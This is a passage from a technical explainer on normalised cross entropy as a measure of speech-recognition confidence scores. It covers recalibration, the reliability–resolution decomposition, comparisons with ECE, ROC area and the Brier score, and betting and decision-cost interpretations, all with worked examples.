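| Dinner-party conversations | 0.015 | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.252 |
| Audiobooks with background noise | −94.241 | 0.364 | 0.248 | 0.346 |

For words, SR-CEM scored below the raw confidences in two of the eight tests. A trained network can score below zero even on familiar speech. TruCLeS, a competing network with 5.4 million parameters, scored −0.026 for words from the transducer.

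### A score of −94

The −94.241 for raw tokens on noisy speech is so far from the other scores in the table that it needs a separate explanation. Jia and Van hamme's other figures for these tokens suggest a fault in the numbers, although they take the noisy results as a sign that confidence estimation is harder in noise.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 95 percentage points, so either the confidences were near 0 and nearly all the tokens were correct, or the confidences were near 1 and nearly all the tokens were wrong. The token error rate was only 7.4%, so the confidences must have been near 0. If about 95% of the tokens were correct, a score of −94.241 means an average loss of about 27 bits per token, and a typical correct token had a confidence of a few billionths.

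The recogniser chooses from 5,000 tokens, so the top-ranked token at any step has a probability of at least 1/5,000. Even if every confidence had been that low, the score would have been about −40. The raw word confidences are also hard to reconcile with the token figures. They are supposed to be means of the token confidences, so if those were near zero, the word confidences would be too, but their score was 0.248.

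The most likely explanation is that the token confidences were on the wrong scale when the score was calculated. This is inferred from the published figures, and Jia and Van hamme report no such fault. A wrong scale may not fully explain the result, because rescaling would have left the ranking intact, yet the area under the ROC curve was 0.524, close to chance, compared with 0.907 for SR-CEM on the same task. The calculation may have looked up the probabilities of the wrong tokens, most of which would be tiny. In any case, −94 isn't good evidence of how noise affects confidence estimates.

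*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* provides better evidence. It tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on sentences with added noise at many levels. When the noise was up to 5 decibels louder than the speech, the token confidences scored 0.224. When it was 15 to 18 decibels louder (roughly 30 to 60 times the power), they scored −0.893, and 22.4% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. Even with such severe overconfidence, the cross entropy was less than twice the baseline entropy.

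The same researchers trained a small network to find tokens that looked overconfident and lower their confidence. This raised the score to −0.051 in the heaviest noise, still just below the constant's score of 0, but cut it from 0.224 to 0.159 in the milder noise. The network had trained only on heavy noise and could only lower confidences, so it probably lowered many that were already about right.

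### What to do about a negative score

A user who can't improve confidences that score below zero should report the average accuracy instead, estimated from similar data. At 80% accuracy, an estimate that is five percentage points too low lowers the score by only 0.014.

That would often throw away useful information, though. If we divide all ten confidences in the example by ten, the score falls from 0.415 to −3.03, but the predictions stay in the same order, and multiplying by ten restores the original score. Weather forecasters have the same problem. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that some skilful forecasts score below zero against the long-run average.

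Real systems can recover in much the same way. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) reports raw token confidences that were informative but scored −0.195, from a recogniser with a word error rate of 7.5% on clean audiobook speech. The researchers then fitted a mapping on separate speech that changed the values but kept their order, and the score on the test speech rose to 0.166. For whole words, it rose from −0.180 to 0.269.

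The fault in that recogniser may have been underconfidence. It was trained with label smoothing, which sets the training targets below full certainty. With smoothing, the raw tokens scored −0.195 on the clean speech and 0.131 on a harder set, where more of the words were wrong. Without it, the scores were 0.106 and −0.131. We would expect this pattern if smoothing lowered the confidences, which hurts the score when most tokens are correct and helps when more of them are wrong. The sign of the score doesn't show whether the confidences are too high or too low, so comparing the average confidence with the average accuracy is useful before trying to correct them.

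Some researchers recalibrate confidences before calculating the score. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025) sorts them into bins and corrects each bin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, also applied a mapping first. Their recogniser was trained on audiobooks. After the mapping, its own confidences scored 0.168 on recorded talks and 0.264 on telephone calls. A confidence network that was also trained on the recogniser's transcripts of the new speech, and used a language model built from matching text, reached 0.347 and 0.469. These scores aren't comparable with Jia and Van hamme's −0.485, which was calculated without such a correction.

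The mapping works best when it is fitted on the kind of data it will be applied to. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this with a model that makes decisions about text. Changing the text to capitals lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A mapping fitted on the original text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the text in capitals reduced it to 0.116. The old mapping still helped, but a user whose data has changed would do better to label some of the new data and fit a new mapping.

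Recalibration can't help if the order of the confidences is also wrong. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) selected the 100 noisy recordings on which Whisper-Tiny, a small version of Whisper, was most confident. Their word error rate was 83.61%, higher than on the full test set. A mapping that keeps the order would still rank these recordings highest, so in a case like this the average accuracy is the safer choice.

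## Does it reward calibration or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Normalised cross entropy rewards both, and it measures both in bits. If we group the predictions by confidence, the score is the information that the groups give about correctness, minus a penalty for confidence values that don't match each group's accuracy, all divided by the baseline entropy.

### Splitting the cross entropy

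Suppose a system uses only a few different confidences. Put the nₖ predictions with confidence cₖ into group k, and let aₖ be the fraction of them that are correct. Each group is then a small test set in which every prediction has the same confidence. We already know what a constant loses: the entropy of the labels plus the relative entropy between the accuracy and the constant. Writing D(a, c) for a log₂(a/c) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − c)), and averaging over the groups in proportion to their size, we get

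CE = Σ (nₖ/N) H(aₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N) D(aₖ, cₖ)

The same equation holds if we replace every confidence with the average accuracy p. The left side is then the baseline entropy:

H(p) = Σ (nₖ/N) H(aₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N) D(aₖ, p)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the term they share, which leaves

CE = H(p) − Σ (nₖ/N) D(aₖ, p) + Σ (nₖ/N) D(aₖ, cₖ)

The three terms on the right are the uncertainty, the resolution and the reliability error, so

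NCE = (resolution − reliability error) / uncertainty

Uncertainty is another name for the baseline entropy, which the confidences can't change.

Resolution measures how much the accuracy of the groups differs from the overall average. It is zero if every group has the same accuracy, because knowing a prediction's group then tells us nothing about whether it is correct. It can't exceed the uncertainty, and it reaches that limit when every group is either all correct or all wrong. The confidences affect resolution only through how they group the predictions. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide for weather forecasters, points out that a forecast system can have resolution even when its forecasts are wrong.

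Reliability error measures how far each group's confidence is from its accuracy. It is zero for a calibrated system and has no upper limit, which is why NCE has a maximum of 1 but no minimum.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score in this way in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the same split works for every strictly proper score, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes in 1982. The version in bits comes from *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, describe resolution as correct information and the reliability term as wrong information. (Forecasters usually call the last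 term just "reliability", although a high value is bad. Weijs and his colleagues remark that "unreliability" would be more accurate.)

### The ten predictions again

The ten predictions from the earlier example fall into three groups.

| Confidence | Predictions | Fraction correct | Contribution to resolution (bits) | Contribution to reliability error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0.193 | 0.091 |
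| 0.6 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.232 | 0.051 |
| All | 10 | 0.8 | 0.446 | 0.147 |

The uncertainty is 0.722 bits, so the score is (0.446 − 0.147)/0.722 = 0.415, as before. The single prediction at 0.3 contributes more than half of the resolution, because its group's accuracy is 0%, far from the average of 80%.

Changing the three confidences to the observed fractions (1, 0.667 and 0) would remove the reliability error and raise the score to 0.446/0.722 = 0.618. No other three values would give a higher score on these labels.

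But 0.618 is far too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration would achieve on new predictions. A group with one prediction always has an observed accuracy of 0 or 1, so it always looks perfectly informative. Even the group of six is too small. If its predictions were correct 90% of the time, all six would be correct in 53% of samples. Reporting a confidence of 1 because all six were correct would give an infinite loss at the first error.

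We can calculate how much of the figure chance alone could produce. There are 45 ways to choose which two of the ten predictions are wrong. If all 45 are equally likely, the confidences carry no information about correctness, so the score after perfect recalibration should be 0, but it averages 0.25 and is 0.618 in six of the 45 cases.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) describes this as a general problem, in which decomposing a sample's score gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. The problem is worst when every prediction has a different confidence, as in most real systems. Each group then has one member, so the resolution equals the uncertainty and even random confidences seem capable of a perfect score. The usual remedy is to bin similar confidences together, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly,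 because the confidences within a bin differ.

### Mutual information

For a calibrated system, the reliability error is zero, so NCE is the resolution divided by the uncertainty. The resolution is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is the average number of bits by which learning the confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether the prediction is correct.

To see that they are the same, let Y be the correctness label and C the confidence. The uncertainty left after learning C is H(Y | C), the average of the group entropies H(aₖ). Mutual information is by definition H(Y) − H(Y | C), and the second equation above shows that this difference is the resolution. For a calibrated estimator, therefore,

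NCE = I(Y; C) / H(Y)

This explains why speech researchers sometimes call the score "normalised mutual information". The name is accurate only when the confidences are calibrated. Otherwise, NCE is lower than the normalised mutual information by the reliability error divided by the uncertainty.

The information the system has about each prediction also limits the mutual information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the loss that remains after perfect recalibration into two parts. The first is information in the input that the system lost when it reduced the input to a single number. The second is uncertainty that would remain even if the system used the whole input perfectly.

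Their example has two equally common kinds of input, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and one with a 10% chance. A system that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated. If we treat the outcome as a correctness label, that system has an NCE of 0, while one that reports 90% and 10% for the respective inputs has an NCE of 0.531. Recalibration can't raise the first system's score, because it can't distinguish the two kinds of input when both get a report of 50%.

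### What recalibration can change

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a number that depends only on the old one. At most, this removes the reliability error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for any proper loss, the best mapping replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the predictions that have it. Resolution can't rise, because the mapping adds no information about individual predictions, but it can fall if the mapping gives the same number to groups with different accuracies.

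A common method is temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, the temperature T. A neural network computes a raw score for every possible output and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by T before the conversion. For a yes-or-no question, this divides the logarithm of the odds by T. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2 the odds become 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75, and with T = 0.5 they become 81 to 1, a confidence of 0.988. Temperatures above 1 therefore correct overconfidence, and temperatures below 1 correct underconfidence.

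With T = 0.5, each of the ten confidences becomes 0.988, 0.692 or 0.155, and the score rises from 0.415 to 0.569. This suggests that the original values were too close to 0.5, though the earlier warning about small samples still applies.

A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't help if the predictions at 0.5 are correct 70% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the log odds. Ferrer and Ramos show the difference with simulated classifiers that assumed the wrong class frequencies. A method with added constants corrected the probabilities, while temperature scaling left much of the error. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it allows any mapping that never reverses the order of two confidences, but it overfits easily on small samples.

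### Comparison with calibration error and ROC area

Many papers report two other measures instead of NCE. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. ROC area, the measure of discrimination used earlier, compares pairs of correct and incorrect predictions.

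The next table applies all three measures to the ten predictions and to altered versions of them. Each different confidence has its own bin.

| Confidences | ECE | ROC area | Resolution (bits) | Reliability error (bits) | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.446 | 0.147 | 0.415 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.446 | 0.036 | 0.569 |
| Observed fractions | 0 | 0.94 | 0.446 | 0 | 0.618 |
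| All divided by ten | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.446 | 2.634 | −3.03 |
| 0.8 for everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ECE measures only calibration, so calibrated confidences get a perfect result whether they are the most useful or the least useful. ROC area measures only how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is the same for the best version and the one that scores −3.03.

Measures such as ROC area are also imperfect measures of the components they do respond to. For example, two calibrated systems might score the same 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are correct. The first gives a confidence of 0 to 100 of the 200 errors and 0.889 to the other 900 predictions. The second gives 0.923 to 650 predictions, including 50 of the errors, and 0.571 to the rest. Both have an ROC area of 0.75, but the first has an NCE of 0.37 and the second only 0.17, because identifying 100 errors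 with certainty provides more bits of information than the second system's many weaker indications.

Unlike ROC area, resolution also ignores whether the higher scores go to the correct predictions or the incorrect ones. A system that gave 0.2 to every correct prediction and 0.8 to every incorrect one would have the maximum resolution and an ROC area of 0. Recalibration could make its scores perfect by reversing their order, but a method that had to preserve the order could do no better than giving every prediction the average accuracy.

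### One ranking, four scores

*Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* gives a clear example from real speech. Laptev and Ginsburg computed each token's confidence from the probabilities that the recogniser gave to all the tokens in its vocabulary. They raised each probability to the power 1/3 and added the results. The sum is small when one token has nearly all the probability and large when many tokens share it. They converted the sum into a number from 0 to 1 in four ways, combining two definitions of entropy (Tsallis and Rényi) with two scalings (linear and exponential). They gave each word the lowest confidence of its tokens.

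All four formulas give a lower confidence when the sum is larger, so they rank the words in the same order. The recogniser had a word error rate of 5.1% on the test speech, which was the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets.

| Conversion | ROC area (%) | ECE (percentage points) | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, exponential | 85.85 | 28.95 | −2.22 |
| Rényi, exponential | 85.85 | 19.32 | −1.63 |
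| Tsallis, linear | 85.85 | 2.91 | −0.16 |
| Rényi, linear | 85.85 | 5.93 | 0.14 |

Changing only the scaling of the Tsallis version moved the score from −2.22 to −0.16. The words stayed ranked in the same order of confidence, so the whole difference comes from the numerical confidence values.

ECE and NCE give conflicting results for the last two rows. The linear Tsallis version has the lowest ECE of the four but a lower NCE than the constant, probably because its confidences are almost all close to 1. Laptev and Ginsburg report that it covers only a narrow part of the scale, and with about 95% of the words correct and an ECE below 3 points, that part is very likely near the top. ECE counts only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it treats a confidence of 0.99 where accuracy is 0.96 the same as a confidence of 0.53 where accuracy is 0.50. Log loss is much more sensitive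 near the ends of the scale, where a small change in confidence can multiply the implied chance of an error.

### Does the score favour overconfidence when errors are rare?

NCE is based on log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a system can't lower its expected loss by reporting more confidence than it has evidence for, however rare its errors are. This counts against Laptev and Ginsburg's warning that NCE favours overconfident methods when the word error rate is low. Such a fault would be serious, because many current recognisers make few errors.

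At 80% accuracy, overestimates already lower the score more than underestimates do, and the difference grows as errors become rarer. If 95% of the words are correct, a constant confidence of 0.90 is five points too low and scores −0.084, while a constant confidence of 0.999 is about five points too high and scores −0.745.

Laptev and Ginsburg may have noticed a different effect. They wanted confidences that spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so that a user can choose among many thresholds. When nearly all words are correct, spreading the confidences out means giving low values to many correct words. The exponential Tsallis version does this and is off by 29 points on average, so it scores worse than a version whose confidences cluster near 1. A more extreme variant, with the power 1/4 instead of 1/3, had a higher ROC area of 88.24% but an NCE of −3.60, and Laptev and Ginsburg themselves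 describe it as underconfident. NCE therefore gave higher scores to the more confident methods in this comparison because the alternatives' confidences were much less accurate.

Overconfident estimates can also score better by chance on a small test set. If each word has a 95% chance of being correct, a constant confidence of 0.99 scores better than the calibrated 0.95 whenever a sample of 100 words contains two errors or fewer, which happens about 12% of the time. With 1,000 words, 0.99 scores better in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

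### Whisper in heavy noise

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) improved the confidence values while hardly changing how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Their correction for overconfident tokens is a selective form of temperature scaling. One small network flags the tokens, and another sets a separate temperature above 1 for each flagged token.

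The comparison covers 25,450 tokens from speech in which the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the voice. The equal error rate measures discrimination. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of correct tokens rejected, so lower is better.

| Method | ECE | Equal error rate | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.086 | 28.8% | 0.064 |
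| One temperature per noise level | 0.082 | 27.4% | 0.082 |
| One temperature per flagged token | 0.036 | 27.8% | 0.192 |

Selective scaling tripled the NCE but lowered the equal error rate by only one percentage point. The large drop in ECE also suggests that most of the gain in NCE came from a smaller reliability error. The second method has the lowest equal error rate but less than half the NCE of the third.

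Besides the original confidence, the networks used the audio, the token's identity and the scores of rival tokens, so they could have improved the ranking, which ordinary recalibration can't do. In this test they improved it only a little.

Confident errors can become rarer even as calibration gets worse. In the milder noise, where the correction lowered the NCE, the share of tokens that were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7 still fell from 5.1% to 3.8%, while ECE doubled from 0.038 to 0.076.

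### Should anyone report calibration separately?

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose a system during development, not to judge how good its probabilities are. Users need probabilities that lead to good decisions, and a calibrated system can be useless for that. Reporting ECE next to accuracy or ROC area doesn't solve the problem, because the two numbers don't show which system to choose when each system is better on one measure. A proper score combines calibration and discrimination into one number, so it can rank the systems.

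Ferrer and Ramos also object to ECE itself. It is calculated by estimating the true accuracy in each bin from the same data being evaluated, so random variation can look like miscalibration. In a simulation with 400 samples whose probabilities were correct by construction, ECE was still slightly above zero. Its size is also hard to interpret. A speaker-verification system, which estimates whether two recordings have the same speaker, had an ECE of 8.6 points, while a language model that classified text as positive or negative had an ECE of 34.8 points. The language model's ECE was four times higher, but its normalised score was better. When we subtract Ferrer and Ramos's normalised losses from 1 to match the scale used here, the language model scored −0.07 and the speaker system −0.97. Only 2% of the recording pairs had the same speaker, so an average gap of 8.6 points was very large compared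 with the base rate.

Ferrer and Ramos propose replacing ECE with calibration loss, the amount by which recalibration lowers a proper score such as cross entropy. They fit the recalibration on data that isn't used to compute the score. Recalibration removed 99.6% of the speaker system's cross entropy and raised its normalised cross entropy from −0.97 to 0.99.

Their example of a miscalibrated system that beats a calibrated one is less convincing than it looks, because the miscalibrated system won largely by being the better classifier. On a ten-category image test, a recalibrated network scored 0.899 and a larger network with no recalibration scored 0.908, even though a fifth of the larger network's loss came from miscalibration. These scores depend on the probabilities of all ten categories, so they also reward correct classification, and the larger network misclassified about 5% of the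 images, compared with 7.5% for the recalibrated one.

Still, they are right that one proper score should decide between systems that people will use without modification. It also helps to report the components, because the same score can have different causes. Bröcker notes that one forecaster's lack of reliability can outweigh another's lack of resolution, and he argues that both qualities are desirable for reasons that don't depend on any score. The remedies also differ, since a few hundred labelled predictions may be enough to improve reliability by fitting a temperature, whereas higher resolution requires a system that extracts more information from its input.

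How much each component matters depends on how the confidence scores are used. An editor who has time to check the least confident 5% of words in a transcript needs only a good ranking, so a low NCE caused by reliability error is no reason to reject the system. Gupta's ticket software needs either calibrated scores or a threshold adjusted on labelled data.

Calibration loss can satisfy both sides, because it requires only the NCE before and after recalibration on separate data. The score after recalibration estimates how much usable information the confidences contain, and the difference between the two scores shows how much of that information miscalibration obscured. For the recogniser with label smoothing, reporting only the negative score before recalibration would suggest discarding the confidences, while reporting only the positive score afterwards would hide that the original confidences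 were worse than a constant.

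## How does it relate to the scoring rules used in forecasting?

Weather forecasters have long compared forecasts with a simple reference by means of a skill score. NCE is the skill score that results when the loss is log loss and the reference is average accuracy. CAWCR gives the general form as

skill score = (forecast − reference) / (perfect − reference)

where each term is an average score on the same data. The value is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only equals the reference, and negative for a worse one. An exercise in EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, shows how to read it. If the standard temperature forecast is wrong by 2 degrees on average and a forecaster has a skill of 0.25, the forecaster's own average error is 1.5 degrees.

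For NCE, the forecast term is the cross entropy, the reference term is the baseline entropy H(p), and the perfect term is 0, because perfect confidences have no log loss. The formula becomes

(CE − H(p)) / (0 − H(p)) = 1 − CE / H(p)

NCE uses average accuracy as its reference, much as weather forecasting uses climatology, the long-run frequency of an event (for example, rain on 30% of days). Climatology usually comes from past records, but the average accuracy in NCE comes from the test set itself, so the reference should be chosen with some care.

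### From Good's fee to ignorance

The log score goes back to I. J. Good's 1952 paper "Rational Decisions", which discussed what fee a forecaster should earn. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2013) gives Good's fee as log(b × p) if the event happened and log(b × (1 − p)) if it didn't, where p is the forecast probability. The constant b was meant to stop forecasters from making a long-term profit by predicting the average frequency.

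Williamson and his co-authors give b as the entropy of the average frequencies, but for this purpose the logarithm of b has to equal the entropy. Suppose the event happens 80% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.722 bits. With b = 0.722, a forecaster who always said 0.8 would lose 1.19 bits per forecast on average. With log₂(b) = 0.722, the same forecaster would earn nothing on average, and any other forecaster would earn an average of H(p) − CE, which is the numerator of NCE. The ten predictions from the earlier example would earn 0.300 bits each. On this account, Good's fee already compared forecasters with the average, and NCE adds only the division by the baseline.

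Fifty years later, in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, Roulston and Smith (2002) proposed the mean of −log₂(f) as a general score for weather forecasts and named it "ignorance". Here f is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a question with two answers, ignorance is the same as cross entropy in bits.

Roulston and Smith tried the ignorance score on forecasts of whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport would be above or below the average for the time of year. Without a forecast, the ignorance is 1 bit. The European weather centre ECMWF runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, and they used the fraction of runs above the average as the probability. Up to three days ahead, the ignorance was about 0.63 bits, which corresponds to a skill of 0.37. It rose to 1 bit at nine days, a skill of zero.

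If all 51 runs agreed, the raw fraction would be 0 or 1, and a single wrong forecast would make the loss infinite. Roulston and Smith therefore added an imaginary 52nd run, split equally between the two outcomes. This made the lowest possible probability 0.5/52, or about 1%, and the largest possible loss 6.7 bits. They call this method crude, but it ties the limit to the amount of evidence behind the forecast, unlike SCLITE's limit of 23.25 bits.

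### Bits saved in a message

As explained earlier, we can read log loss as the length of a coded message. For confidence estimates, the message would be the list of correctness labels.

Suppose a colleague has checked an editor's 1,000-word transcript and wants to send the editor a file that marks each word as right or wrong. If both know only that 80% of the words are right, the file needs about 722 bits. If both also have confidences for the words like those in the example, the colleague can use short codes for "right" where the confidence is high and for "wrong" where it is low, and the file needs only about 422 bits. The NCE is the proportional reduction in file size, here 41.5%.

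A negative score means that a code based on the confidences makes the file longer than a code based on average accuracy would. AT&T's recogniser of March 2000 gave every word a confidence of 1 and scored −5.741, so a code based on its confidences would have made the file almost seven times as long.

### A bet against the average accuracy

In the second reading, a gambler uses the confidences to decide how to bet. Suppose a bookmaker who knows only the average accuracy, 80%, takes bets on whether each prediction is correct. At fair odds, a winning bet on "correct" returns 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the stake, and a winning bet on "incorrect" returns 1/0.2 = 5 times the stake.

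The gambler divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the confidence. With 100 dollars and a confidence of 0.9, the gambler bets 90 dollars on "correct" and 10 on "incorrect", and ends up with 112.50 dollars if the prediction is correct and 50 if it isn't. The results for the ten predictions are as follows.

| Predictions | Confidence | Correctness label | Each bet multiplies the money by |
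|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 |

After all ten bets, 100 dollars have grown by a factor of 1.125⁶ × 0.75² × 2 × 3.5 = 7.98, to 798 dollars. That is 2.997 doublings, which matches the number of bits the confidences saved compared with the constant. A gambler who knew every label in advance would have multiplied the money by 1.25⁸ × 5² = 149, or 7.219 doublings. NCE is the first number of doublings divided by the second, 2.997/7.219 = 0.415.

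A gambler who bets with the constant 0.8 always gets back exactly the original money. Roulston and Smith state that, in general, gamblers can expect to make money only if their ignorance is lower than the house's. If the incorrect prediction at 0.6 had a confidence of 0.99 instead, the gambler would have only 1% of the money on "incorrect". That bet would multiply the money by 0.05 instead of 2, leaving the gambler with about 20 dollars at the end.

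Dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities is called Kelly betting, after J. L. Kelly, who connected betting with information theory in 1956. It maximises the long-run growth rate but not the average sum won. If the confidence of 0.9 is accurate, staking everything on "correct" returns 1.125 times the money on average, while the proportional bet returns 1.0625 times. But a gambler who stakes everything on each bet has a 65% chance of losing it all within ten bets. Roulston and Smith say that someone betting on the Heathrow forecasts at even odds could expect to gain 29% per bet. This is the compound growth rate, since 2 to the power 0.37 is about 1.29.

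The odds affect how much a gambler wins, but not which of two gamblers does better. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for a given outcome, changing the odds adds the same amount to every forecaster's logarithmic growth. So the difference in bits between two sets of confidences for the same predictions is the same whether the bookmaker offers even odds or odds based on the average accuracy.

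### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, and forecasters still use it widely. For a correct prediction with confidence c, the squared error is (1 − c)², and for an incorrect one it is c². Like log loss, the Brier score is strictly proper.

Giving every prediction the average accuracy p results in a Brier score of p(1 − p), so the Brier skill score of the confidences is

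BSS = 1 − BS / (p(1 − p))

The ten predictions have these squared errors:

| Predictions | Confidence | Correctness label | Squared error with the confidences | Squared error with 0.8 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| All 10 | | | 0.83 | 1.60 |

The Brier score is 0.083, compared with 0.16 for the constant, so the skill score is 1 − 0.083/0.16 = 0.481. The NCE is 0.415. Some authors add up the squared errors of both outcomes, "correct" and "incorrect", which doubles both Brier scores but leaves the skill score unchanged because the factor of 2 cancels.

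Raising the confidence of the incorrect prediction at 0.6 makes the two scores move apart.

| Confidence of the incorrect prediction | Brier skill score | NCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.481 | 0.415 |
| 0.8 | 0.306 | 0.277 |
| 0.95 | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.094 | −0.322 |
| 0.999 | 0.082 | −0.782 |
| 1 | 0.081 | minus infinity |

At 0.99, the confidences score better than the constant on squared error but clearly worse on log loss, because squared error can't exceed 1 while log loss has no limit. When the confidence in an incorrect prediction rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. Its log loss rises by 3.3 bits, because the probability given to the actual outcome falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

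The Brier skill score can still be negative, but it has a minimum at any given average accuracy p. If every confidence is as wrong as possible, the Brier score is 1 and the skill score is 1 − 1/(p(1 − p)), which is −5.25 at 80% accuracy. On real data, AT&T's recogniser had an NCE of −5.741, but its Brier skill score would have been −0.28.

NCE and the Brier skill score can also rank systems differently. Roulston and Smith give the example of an event with a true probability of 25%, which one model always forecasts at 5% and another at 47.5%. If the event is a wrong prediction, the average accuracy is 75% and the models' confidences are 0.95 and 0.525. The first is 20 points too high and the second 22.5 points too low, so the first has the better Brier skill score, −0.21 against −0.27. But the first has the worse NCE, −0.40 against −0.19, because it gives errors a probability of only 5% and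 NCE heavily penalises outcomes that were forecast as very unlikely. A bookmaker who chose the model with the better Brier score could expect to lose money to a gambler who used the other one.

### Both scores as sums of decision costs

Few people who use confidence estimates can divide a stake freely between two outcomes. An editor either checks a word or doesn't. Roulston and Smith make the same point about road crews deciding whether to grit the roads. The betting interpretation doesn't fit such decisions, but the scores relate to them in another way.

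Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 1, and checking a prediction causes a smaller loss, c. If the confidence is accurate, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error, 1 minus the confidence, is greater than c. In Gupta's ticket example, the loss was 1 for a check and 5 for an error, so c was 0.2 and checking was worthwhile below a confidence of 0.8.

Someone with perfect foresight would check only the incorrect predictions. Compared with that ideal, checking a correct prediction wastes c, and leaving an incorrect one unchecked wastes 1 − c. The next table shows the total waste on the ten predictions for different values of c.

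| Cost of a check (c) | Original confidences | Incorrect prediction raised from 0.6 to 0.99 | 0.8 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The original confidences are never worse than the constant at these costs, and at c = 0.2 they avoid three quarters of the waste. They are no better than the constant when the cost of a check is very low or very high, because the user then checks everything or nothing with either one. When the error has a confidence of 0.99, the confidences still help at costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.05 they lead to more than three times as much waste as the constant, because with the constant the user would have checked every prediction and caught the error.

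Both scores add up this waste over all values of c from 0 to 1, but with different weights. Take an incorrect prediction to which the system gave an error probability of q, so that its confidence was 1 − q. A user lets it through if c is at least q, and wastes 1 − c. With a weight of 2 for every value of c, the sum is

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²

which is the squared error. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the factor 1 − c cancels and the sum is

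∫ (1/c) dc from q to 1 = −ln(q)

which is the log loss in natural logarithms. The same calculation works for correct predictions, where the user wastes c whenever c is below q. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to every cost of checking, while log loss gives much more weight to costs close to 0 or 1.

This explains why the two scores differ on the error at 0.99. Raising its confidence to 0.999 affects only users for whom a check costs between 0.1% and 1% of the damage. Those costs make up 0.9% of the range from 0 to 1, so the Brier score hardly changes. Log loss gives every tenfold range of the odds c/(1 − c) the same weight, so these users count as much as all those for whom a check costs between about 1% and 9% of the damage.

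Tammet and colleagues credit the general theorem to Schervish, who proved in 1989 that practically every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of this kind. They also checked the result for log loss in a simulation where two models reported on the same question and a formula combined their reports into one probability. When the formula was a simple average but the correct method was to multiply the odds, log loss was 0.0891 bits per question higher than with the correct probability. Adding up the extra decision costs with the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gave the same 0.0891 bits.

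The simulation also shows that comparing methods at a single threshold can miss a difference between them. When a check cost half the damage, averaging led to the same decisions as multiplying the odds, so the two methods wasted the same amount. When a check cost 0.2, averaging wasted 0.182 per question, while multiplying the odds, the correct method, wasted 0.165. If one set of confidences wastes less than another at every checking cost, it scores better under every proper scoring rule. The choice of rule matters only when one set is better at some costs and worse at others.

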